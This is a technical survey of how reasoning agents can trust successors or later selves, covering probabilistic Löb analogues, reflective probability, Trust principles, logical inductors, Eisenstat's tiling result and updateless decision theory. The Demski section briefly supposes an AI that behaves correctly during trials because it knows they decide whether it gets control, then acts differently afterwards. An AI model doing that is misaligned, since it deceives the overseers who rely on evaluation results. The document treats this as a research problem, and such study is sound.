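An agent that weighs probabilities can rely on a successor without a proof that the successor's conclusions are true. The agent only needs a high enough credence in a statement φ, given that the successor has come to believe φ, and in some decisions 0.7 is enough. It can also take the successor's past record into account.

Logicians studying this kind of trust asked whether a system can have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities without running into paradox. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) asked when an agent should adopt someone else's probabilities, or let that person decide for it.

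### Armstrong's argument

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked what becomes of Löb's theorem if "T proves φ" is replaced by "the system gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a". The analogue of the theorem would be this, for every a below 1:

if the system proves "if P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, then φ", then it proves φ

The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that T proves "□φ implies □□φ". In Armstrong's probabilistic version of this condition, if P(φ) is at least 1 − a, the system can be almost certain that P(φ) is at least 1 − a − b, where b can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Löb's argument fails under this version because it needs the final threshold to equal the initial one, and b makes it slightly lower.

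The analogue could still be true even though the proof fails, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Here the threshold is 0.9 and ⊥ is a contradiction.

1. The system proves ¬⊥, so it also proves that P(¬⊥) is at least 0.95.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it proves that P(⊥) is at most 0.05.
3. It has now refuted "P(⊥) ≥ 0.9". A conditional whose first half is false is true, so the system proves "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.9, then ⊥".
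4. If the analogue of Löb's theorem held, the system would also prove ⊥, which no consistent system does.

The third step does not work with proofs in place of probabilities because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that it does not prove ⊥.

Armstrong thought that no obstacle of this kind remained to stop identical probabilistic systems from trusting each other to within a tiny margin. But the argument gives an agent no reason to trust anything. The system can prove the conditional in step 3 only because it already knows that the conditional's first half is false. In the two-door example, the present agent needs a credence that the left door pays, given that B has become confident that it does. Armstrong's argument allows this credence to be either 0.9 or 0.1.

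*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later forum post, points out a drawback of losing Löb's theorem. Some results in proof-based decision theory depend on the theorem, including a method by which two programs cooperate after reasoning about each other's proofs, and these results do not carry over directly to probabilistic agents.

### A probability assignment that describes itself

Armstrong's argument assumes a system that knows a good deal about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that such a system can exist in *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic* (2013). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

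They start with a theory T and add a symbol P to its language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. An assignment of probabilities to all these sentences is coherent if it gives every theorem of T probability 1, gives contradictions probability 0, and always satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). The reflection principle then requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

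if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. The principle's inequalities must be strict. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* identifies a version with ≤ in the first half. If a and b were both equal to P(φ), that version would require certainty that a number is both above and below itself.

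The gap between "very nearly 0.7" and "exactly 0.7" deals with the liar paradox. Let H be the sentence "the probability of H is below 0.3".

- If P(H) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of this, and so certain of H. P(H) would then be 1.
- If P(H) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that H is false. P(H) would then be 0.
- So P(H) is exactly 0.3.

The system cannot be certain that P(H) is exactly 0.3, because it would then be certain that H is false. Instead, it assigns probability 0.3 to P(H) being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to P(H) being 0.3 or slightly above.

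The proof that such an assignment exists works by a fixed point:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments. A mixture of two of them is also coherent, and the limit of a sequence of them is too.
2. For each assignment P, collect the coherent assignments that describe P correctly, meaning that they are certain of "a < P(φ) < b" whenever it is true of P. There is always at least one, since one can simply read the symbol P as standing for the actual table of P's values.
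3. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and a sequence of correct descriptions of them approaches some limit, then the limit describes P correctly. Strict inequalities are needed here, because a value strictly between a and b stays there when the assignment changes by a small enough amount.
4. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment is in its own collection. It describes itself correctly.

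This proof doesn't show how to find the assignment, and if T is as strong as Peano arithmetic, no program can compute one to any desired precision. If a program could, it could also go through all the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to T, always choosing an option that still has a probability above zero. The result would be a consistent, computable theory that settles every sentence, but the strengthened form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory.

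*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the forum post that presented the paper, stated that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved and called for a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. In a comment on the post, a reader objected that the paper does not show that the probability assignment is definable in the language it describes. The symbol P has the right values, but no formula of the original theory defines them, so an agent could not derive the principle from a description of its own program. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* avoids the paradoxes in another way, under which some self-referential sentences have only a range of possible probabilities.

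A second sentence shows how the system can be certain of something false about itself. Let K be "the probability of K is below 1". If P(K) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of K, which would make P(K) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so P(K) is 1. The system is therefore certain of K, which means it is certain of the false claim that P(K) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that P(K) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It therefore believes that P(K) falls short of 1 by some fraction 1/n, while ruling out every particular n.

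*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment with the reflection property has the defect of giving all its probability to non-standard models, which satisfy the axioms but contain additional numbers larger than every ordinary natural number. Agents that reason with such an assignment can also fall into the procrastination paradox, which has the same pattern.

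According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the system must also give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle for all sentences. This is because the system is certain that P(K) is below 1, but if it supposes that it is coherent and reflective, it can repeat the argument above and conclude that P(K) is 1. An agent of this kind can have accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities, but it cannot assign positive probability to a successor of the same design having this property in general.

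None of this is a rule for approving successors, and neither is the rough extension to expected utility in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper. That paper left open what basic decision criterion a self-modifying probabilistic agent should use.

### When to adopt someone else's probabilities

Epistemologists start from agents that already have probabilities and ask how these should depend on an expert's. The expert can be another person, the agent's future self, or whatever opinion the evidence supports. The best-known proposal is Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984 for future selves. In its conditional form, it requires

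P(φ | my later credence in φ is x) = x

It follows that the agent's credence now should equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, notes that the principle has many apparent counterexamples. Ulysses, for example, knows that when he hears the Sirens he will be sure that he ought to steer towards them, but he has no reason to be sure of it now. Briggs's "Qualified Reflection" therefore restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will learn only truths and will update on them by conditional probability. To apply this version to a successor, the agent would already need to know a great deal about how the successor forms its beliefs.

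Reflection also fails when the expert is "modest", meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. There are two possibilities, *a* and *b*, and the agent thinks them equally likely. If *a* is true, the expert's credence in *a* is 0.9; if *b* is true, its credence in *b* is 0.8. If the agent learns that the expert's credence in *a* is 0.9, it can infer that *a* is true, so its own credence in *a* should rise to 1, but Reflection requires 0.9. The agent still has good reason to let this expert bet on its behalf, because whichever possibility is true, the expert is more confident of it than the agent is.

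New Reflection, a popular repair, requires the agent to adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This fixes the example but permits too much. Suppose the expert instead always gives the *false* possibility a credence of 0.8. New Reflection still holds, because the agent knows whether a or b is true once it learns which expert it is dealing with, and the expert would know too on learning that it is the expert. The weaker requirement that the agent's credence match the expert's average credence also holds, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. But an agent that lets this expert choose between even-money bets on a and b is certain to lose.

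### Trust and free evidence

A better test, then, is whether the agent would want the expert to make its decisions. This connects deference to an older result by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1967 Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. If e ranges over what the agent might observe and a over its acts, and the act itself does not affect e, then

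Σ P(e) × max E(u | a, e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × E(u | a, e)

On the left, the agent picks the best act separately for each observation, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. It could pick that same act after every observation, so the left-hand side is never smaller.

Suppose the doors are equally likely to pay and the agent can get a free hint that is right 90 per cent of the time. Without the hint, the agent takes the 60, but with it, the agent opens the door indicated, which is worth 90. If the hint is right only 55 per cent of the time, following it is worth 55, so the agent ignores it and takes the 60.

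Good's proof assumes that the agent is never unsure what its evidence supports. Dorst, in *Evidence*, drops this assumption and looks for the principle that makes evidence worth using even so. His answer is Trust, whose simplest form is

P(φ | the expert's credence in φ is at least t) ≥ t

The exact figure in Reflection has become a lower limit. If the expert's credences go up and down with the truth, the news that its credence in φ is *at least* t can't count against φ, although the news that it is exactly t sometimes can. The modest expert with credences of 0.9 and 0.8 passes this test, and the one that always favours the false possibility fails it. (The full principle applies the same condition to the expert's conditional credences.)

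Trust also limits how far an agent's doubts about its own judgement can separate its credence in a claim φ from the credence it thinks its evidence supports. If an agent is at least 0.9 confident that its evidence supports a credence of at least 0.9 in φ, its own credence in φ must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Dorst proved that Trust is necessary for an agent to always prefer using free evidence, and that it is sufficient in a large class of models, where any doubt about what the evidence supports comes from doubt about what the evidence is. He conjectured that it is sufficient in general, but he and later co-authors found a counterexample. In it, the agent's credences in three possibilities are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29 in the first but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. Whichever possibility is true, the expert expects the bet to gain (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 respectively),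 so letting the expert decide means taking the bet. The agent satisfies Trust towards this expert, but by its own credences it expects to lose 0.26 by letting the expert decide.

The principle of Total Trust does work in general, at least with finitely many possibilities. It extends the condition from sentences to quantities, requiring the agent's estimate of any quantity X to be at least t, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t. Dorst and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the agent would let the expert make every possible decision for it, and exactly when the agent expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

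Few experts deserve this much trust. *Local Trust*, a forum post based on the same work, restricts the condition to certain questions, such as tomorrow's weather. In its example, an agent would have a credence of 0.7 in rain on hearing a forecaster say 75 per cent, and 0.75 on hearing only that she is at least 75 per cent confident. A bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't breaks even at a probability of 0.72. If the forecaster's confidence is 75 per cent, she would take the bet, but the agent, with a credence of 0.7, would rather she did not. Averaged over all the forecasts at which she would take it, though, the agent expects to gain 3. If it has to choose between her judgement and its own before hearing the forecast, it should choose hers. It would do better to hear the forecast and then decide for itself, but an agent that hands over control can no longer do that.

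Good's theorem and later results based on it also assume that the expert's probabilities are combined with the *agent's* utilities. Dorst explicitly sets aside the costs of using evidence, the risk of misusing it, and any change in values it causes. A successor might introduce all three, so the present agent has to assess them separately.

### The two doors

In the two-door example, suppose first that the present agent is sure that B is right 90 per cent of the time. Handing over is worth 90, as before. Now suppose that the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to a fault in B that makes it right only 10 per cent of the time. Its credence that B picks correctly becomes

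c = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Handing over is then worth 66, which still beats the certain 60. If the probability of the fault were above 0.375, the agent should keep the 60.

| View of B | Picks left, left pays | Picks right, right pays | Picks wrongly | Value of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 90 |
| 0.3 chance of the fault | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 66 |
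| No better than a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Certainly has the fault | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 10 |

In every row, B is equally likely to pick either door, and each door is equally likely to pay. The rows differ only in the present agent's joint beliefs, which are how likely it thinks each combination of a choice and a paying door is.

The calculation does not use B's confidence. Suppose that B always ends up 0.9 confident in one of the doors, whether or not it has the fault, and that it can take the safe payment instead. In the second row, the agent's credence in the left door, given that B's is at least 0.9, is only 0.66, so the agent does not satisfy Trust towards B and expects only 66 from B's preferred door. It should still hand over if the safe payment is 60. If the payment were 70, it should refuse, because B would expect 90 from the door and open it. An agent can therefore be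 right to hand over a single decision without satisfying Trust, but it then has to assess each decision separately.

Good's theorem gives the value of learning more about B before deciding. If a free test revealed whether B has the fault, the agent would hand over if B passed, which has probability 0.7, and keep the 60 otherwise. The expected value would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81, which is 15 more than without the test. This calculation assumes that the test reveals the fault, and the agent must also use its own credences to judge whether it does.

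All of these calculations take the 0.9 and the 0.3 as inputs. Trust and its relatives can show that an agent's attitude to B does not justify deferring to B, but they don't measure how reliable B is. The probability assignment of Christiano and his co-authors doesn't either, because it gives every theorem of T probability 1, which raises the problem of logical omniscience again. Logical inductors can be uncertain about computations they have not finished, and they satisfy a form of trust in their own later beliefs.

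## Logical inductors and trust in later beliefs

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe reasoners that are not logically omniscient and prove that they come to trust their own later beliefs. Such a reasoner can be uncertain whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Anyone with a computer can find out, but until they do, they may reasonably give each answer a credence of 0.5.

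### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price. The price represents the reasoner's credence in φ.

A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before this process proves or disproves them.

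A *trader* is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. Each day it uses the prices so far to determine how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. Traders must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 0.5" when its price is below 0.5 and sell it when it isn't, making a profit at every price. If the orders change continuously, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither.

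A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the shares might be worthless, so the trader risks the finite sum it has spent on them. After that, every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

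Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself. Ten shares of φ at $0.20 each and ten of ψ at $0.30 each cost $5 in total, and they are worth at least $10 once the process has published "φ or ψ".

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, paraphrases this as a requirement that no such trader can reliably make money. The criterion relaxes the standard set by a classical argument for the laws of probability, which says that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. An inductor's prices may occasionally allow such bets, as long as no efficient strategy can keep finding them.

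### How the algorithm meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. Given a single known trader, it searches for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. A rule can raise each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it cannot profit whatever turns out to be true.

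The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, this adds up to less than $1. To deal with every efficient trader at once, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lists all efficient traders, by pairing every program with every possible time limit.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that might exceed it.
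3. It merges the traders into one firm, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b). Only the first n traders take part on day n.
4. It sets each day's prices against the firm.

If an efficient trader exploited the market, its weighted profits would grow without limit, while the other traders' weighted losses would total at most $2. The firm would then exploit the market too, but its gains always stay below $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

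The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". But it shows that the criterion can be met, and their other theorems hold for anything that meets it.

### What an inductor learns

If an efficient program generates an infinite series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the probability a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't prove φₙ for another million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. If B always solves a certain series of puzzles, and a long calculation would confirm each solution, the inductor can come to assign a high probability, without running B, to B's solving the next puzzle.

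If no efficient method can predict the answers, the price approaches how often the answer is yes. The price of the statement that the nth digit of π is a 7 approaches 0.1, assuming that late digits are hard to predict. If B is right in nine puzzles out of ten and no efficient method can find a pattern in its mistakes, the price of the statement that B is right approaches 0.9. This limit is the credence c that the earlier calculations had to take as given.

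An inductor can also gain confidence in a theory that its own theory cannot prove consistent. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes confident that no ZFC proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. That could cover every proof a successor will have time to write. The probability it assigns to "ZFC is consistent" stays below 1, because Peano arithmetic does not settle the question for proofs of every length.

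### The self-trust theorem

An inductor can estimate quantities as well as price sentences. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, its estimate Eₙ(X) is the average of its prices for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, up to "X > (n−1)/n". Let f(n) be some day after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows,

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ( E_f(n)(Xₙ) ) → 0

A logical inductor's present estimate of a quantity approaches the estimate it expects to have later. It doesn't give a quantity a low estimate while expecting to give it a high one later.

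The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes on the supposition that its later price is high. Choose a threshold pₙ for each sentence φₙ, and let αₙ indicate whether the price on day f(n) is above the threshold. More exactly, αₙ is 0 if the price is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by some small margin δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

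Eₙ( 1(φₙ) × αₙ ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ( αₙ )

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing by Eₙ(αₙ) gives a rough version that is easier to read:

P_now( φ | the later price of φ is above p ) ≳ p

A logical inductor may assign φ a low probability today. But its current probability for φ is about 0.95 or more, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 0.95. This has the same form as the Trust principle, with the inductor's later self as the expert. It gives the positive reason for trust that Armstrong's argument lacked, but only for trust in the inductor's own later beliefs.

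A trader enforces the result. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and let α be the sentence "the later price of φ is above 0.9". The inductor charges 0.50 for a share of α but only 0.40 for a share of "φ and α", so its credence in φ given α is only 0.8. The trader proceeds as follows:

1. It buys one share of "φ and α" for 0.40 and sells 0.9 shares of α for 0.45, which leaves it with 0.05 in cash.
2. It waits for the later day. If the price of φ is not above 0.9, both kinds of share are worthless and it keeps the 0.05.
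3. If the price is above 0.9, a share of "φ and α" is now as good as a share of φ. The trader sells it for more than 0.9, pays the 0.9 it owes on α, and again keeps at least 0.05.

Until the later day, the trader could be down by as much as 0.85, so it finishes one round before starting the next. If the inductor kept making mistakes of this size, the trader would gain 0.05 in every round and exploit the market. The published proof, which is more general, shows that on the later day the inductor's beliefs about its own prices are accurate enough to satisfy the inequality, and that an inductor learns in advance to satisfy such inequalities.

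The theorem uses a gradual threshold because a version with a sharp one would be false for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "on the later day, my price for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the right credence in φ on that supposition is 0. An inductor's credence is near 0, which contradicts the sharp version. The later price ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. If the inductor supposes only that the price is very close to 0.5, its credence in φ is about 0.5. It can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to do better than that self on a paradoxical sentence.

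### Why the result holds only in the limit

The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, and a finite number of mistakes never produces those. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor is still an inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. For example, if every price were set to 0 on day 23, the self-trust theorem would still be true of the inductor but would offer no protection on that day.

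The algorithm's construction gives an idea of how many mistakes are possible. The firm gains less than $1, and the other traders lose at most $2 after weighting, so trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the trader in the example is number 20 on the list and has a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If the trader gains 5 cents from each mistake, the inductor could make the same mistake about 126 million times. It might learn much sooner, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

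There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day after which the price would stay near 1 if the sentence were provable. One could then determine whether any sentence is provable by searching both for a proof and for a price that is too low after that day, since one of the two would always turn up. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations.

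### Eisenstat's tiling result

A tiling result has to cover what an agent does with its beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited one for an agent that acts on an inductor's estimates. On every turn, the agent takes either action 0 or action 1. A computable utility function U gives each infinite sequence of actions a value between 0 and 1, and a long enough opening stretch of the sequence fixes this value almost exactly. On each turn, the agent compares

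U(past actions, 0, then whatever I choose)

U(past actions, 1, then whatever I choose)

and takes the action with the higher estimate. Late actions make less and less difference to U, so without some correction all policies would eventually look equally good. The theorem therefore uses utilities rescaled on each turn, so that the differences do not automatically vanish.

Let X be any efficient program that outputs an action for each turn, and let m be a fixed number of turns. Under one main assumption, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by letting X choose for up to m turns and then taking over again. As before, this holds up to an error that shrinks to zero. The assumption is that the agent's estimate for "I choose by my usual rule" approaches its estimate for the particular action the rule selects. This must hold whatever actions replace the last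 few in the agent's record, and the gap must close at a rate that an efficient program can bound.

The proof extends the agent's trust one turn at a time:

1. For a single turn, the assumption implies that choosing by the rule is worth as much as the action the rule selects. That action has the highest estimate, so it is worth at least as much as X's action.
2. Suppose the agent rates its own choices at least as highly as k turns of X. After those k turns, a later self would decide whether to choose for itself or let X have another turn. By the reasoning in step 1, it would rate its own choice at least as highly.
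3. The agent's present estimates match the estimates it expects to have later. So it already rates "k turns of X, then me" at least as highly as "k + 1 turns of X, then me".
4. It therefore rates its own choices at least as highly as k + 1 turns of X. The argument repeats until it reaches m.

The proof justifies one point about how quickly the estimates converge only informally. Even if the proof is correct, the theorem gives the agent a reason to keep its own rule, but no way to recognise a successor that would do better.

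### What stands in the way of a general result

The proof requires the agent to replace "the action X takes" with a specific 0 or 1, so the agent must be able to work out X's actions in advance. It could not do this in time if X looked at its surroundings or consulted prices the inductor had not yet set. But Vinge's principle implies that a successor worth having will usually be unpredictable in this way. The proof likewise replaces "I choose" with the specific action that the agent's later self would choose. A more general result would let an agent rely on a later choice without having to specify it.

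The main assumption also requires good judgement about pasts that never happened. An agent that always acts in one way gets no data about what would happen if it acted differently, so its mistakes about those outcomes can persist. The effect of rewriting its source code is especially hard to judge, because the agent has no experience of running the new code.

Some environments violate the assumption. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives a utility of 0 to the action it predicts and 1 to the other. The agent then estimates a utility of 0 for "I choose by my rule" but 0.5 for each particular action. If the environment keeps simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself.

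Because U takes actions as its input, the agent can calculate afterwards what a different action would have achieved. This provides some of the missing feedback, but it can't account for an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum in a second box. The agent recalculates with the prediction held fixed, finds that taking both boxes always pays more, and takes both. Many decision theorists consider this a mistake.

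The agent could instead estimate utility conditional on its taking certain actions, but any particular long sequence of actions is very improbable, and the estimate divides by that probability. If the probability is 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.5.

An inductor also cannot concentrate on the sentences that describe its own situation. The number of possible action records doubles every turn, so Eisenstat's version gives the traders a list of the agent's past actions. If the agent remembered only its last few actions, it might think of the earlier ones as "whatever I would have chosen". Once it forgot X's first action, the later self would assume that it had chosen that action by its own rule, and would assess the wrong past. The theorem would then cover only as many turns as the agent remembers. More generally, a later self's opinion is a less reliable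 guide if that self will have lost information the present agent has. An agent that rewrites itself also needs a description of its past that remains correct after the rewrite, such as "the actions of whichever program was in charge on each turn".

Finally, the result does not extend from a fixed m to a number of turns that keeps growing. Each extra turn adds conditions that the estimates must satisfy. If the estimates take longer to satisfy each new condition than the one before, they may never satisfy all of them on the same turn. The agent is then like a swimmer who knows that steady swimming would get her to a distant island, but stays on the shore because she isn't sure she will keep going. If she has a 0.99 chance of continuing at each of 100 independent points, her chance of arriving is only about 0.37.

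*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post, aims at a result for all environments. It gives conditions under which expected-utility agents would tile, and an inductor meets some of them in the limit. Its author warned that the proof might have serious problems. The argument relied in part on the agent giving probability 1 to exactly the true sentences, and a reader pointed out in a comment that inductors do not do this even in the limit. If a sentence is true but the theory cannot prove it, the inductor's probability for it stays below 1.

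### A single, irreversible handover

Suppose the two-door puzzle is repeated every day with new doors, and the agent learns each result before the next puzzle. The value of handing over is 100 times the price of "B picks the paying door today". If B is right nine times out of ten and the price stays at 0.5, a trader who buys one share a day gains an average of 0.40 per share, so the price has to rise.

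This argument depends on timely feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error goes to zero if it can learn each result before pricing the next case. Without such feedback, they guarantee only that the average error repeatedly comes close to zero. In their example, one late digit of π determines whether a single sentence is true, another determines the truth of the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but after a group of a billion true sentences, almost every sentence so far has been true, so the prices look badly wrong.

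Now suppose there is only one puzzle and the handover is final. If the price of "B picks the paying door" is 0.5 when 0.9 would be reasonable, a trader who notices can gain at most 50 cents a share, and only once. A single finite gain does not violate the criterion. On the day of the decision, the price could therefore be 0.5, in which case the agent refuses a good B, or 0.99, in which case it may accept a faulty one. The price will converge to the truth once the deductive process has settled which door pays and what B does, but the agent must decide before then.

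The agent could first give B a thousand trial puzzles and treat the real decision as the next in the series. But the guarantee applies in the long run, not to any particular case. Also, "B picks correctly in a trial" and "B picks correctly once it has control" are different sentences, and the agent gets no feedback on the second until it hands over control.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, another forum post, describes how such a gap can last forever. An agent can take either $5 or $10 each day, and its utility is the amount it takes. One trader starts with most of the wealth in the market and bets that utility will be low if the agent takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet again the next day.

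A rich trader could likewise keep the estimated payoff of giving B control below 60, and the agent would never discover the mistake. If the agent sometimes took the $10 at random, it would get the missing feedback. But if a handover is irreversible, a random trial could be the disaster the agent wants to avoid.

### When one inductor should trust another

The self-trust theorem concerns an inductor's own later prices, but B may be a different reasoner. Demski now studies this case. His project description for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress. He asks when one inductor should trust the other. He previously looked for decision procedures that are trustworthy in the widest possible range of problems, partly by trying to combine updateless decision theory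 with learning. He has given that work lower priority so that he can model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies, using agents that decide by their updated beliefs.

The trader argument for self-trust does not apply directly to human trust in an AI. That trader profits by selling φ at the inductor's own later price, but a trader in the human market cannot sell at the AI's price. It has to wait until the human market's price moves to match the AI's or the human deductive process settles the question. People could learn in this way how reliable the AI is on questions they can check. Relying on it for other questions would also require assuming that its record on the checkable ones extends to them.

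Demski gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He argues that intelligence makes observations harder to generalise from, because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. If B knows its trial results will determine whether it gets control, it may choose correctly in every trial and differently afterwards.

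## A tiling theorem for updateless expected-utility agents

An agent can think well of its later self's reasoning and still want to control what that self does. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. This definition is relative to a list of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles when an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves relative to a list that includes changes that would remove those properties.

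The two parties can also be different agents. Demski and colleagues hope that such theorems will eventually apply to people who trust an AI system, and to AI systems that let people make their own decisions, including the decision to shut the system down. Their current theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches, concern an agent that can change its own responses.

This agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates every choice by the probabilities the agent started with. Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It was a natural candidate for a tiling theorem, but Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) that he still knew of none.

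### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that updates its beliefs in the ordinary way will sometimes want to bind its later self. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from 2009, is the standard example. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this.

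Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that has updated on heads refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would therefore like to rewrite itself so that it pays. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories both have this inconsistency: causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect on learning that the agent had done it.

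A UDT agent still values paying at $45 after seeing heads, so it pays. It has no reason to bind itself beforehand, since its later self will pay anyway.

Whether paying is rational is disputed. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* notes that the benefit goes to other possible selves, whereas the agent that has seen heads loses $10. One could reconcile the two views by saying that UDT identifies the best policy and the ordinary theories identify the best act. Demski rejects this in *Coherent Care* (2026) because he regards an agent as a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose. Whichever answer is right after heads, the updating agent would want to change itself, which is enough to show that it does not tile.

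Demski acknowledges in the same essay that UDT has a drawback. It needs a prior, which a decision problem does not supply. UDT also permanently keeps using that prior to evaluate policies, so it "in some senses, does not learn", in the words of LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*.

### Two versions of the theory

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the agent's memories count as part of the observation. A single pair of an observation and an action is a *policy-point*. Let p be the agent's prior, u its utility, and π* the agent's own name for whatever policy it turns out to have. The first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses one policy-point at a time:

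π*(o) = the action a that maximises E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

The condition means "I do a when I observe o". UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π that maximises E_p(u | π* = π)

Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. Pressing green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and one of each pays nothing. The agent knows the payments throughout.

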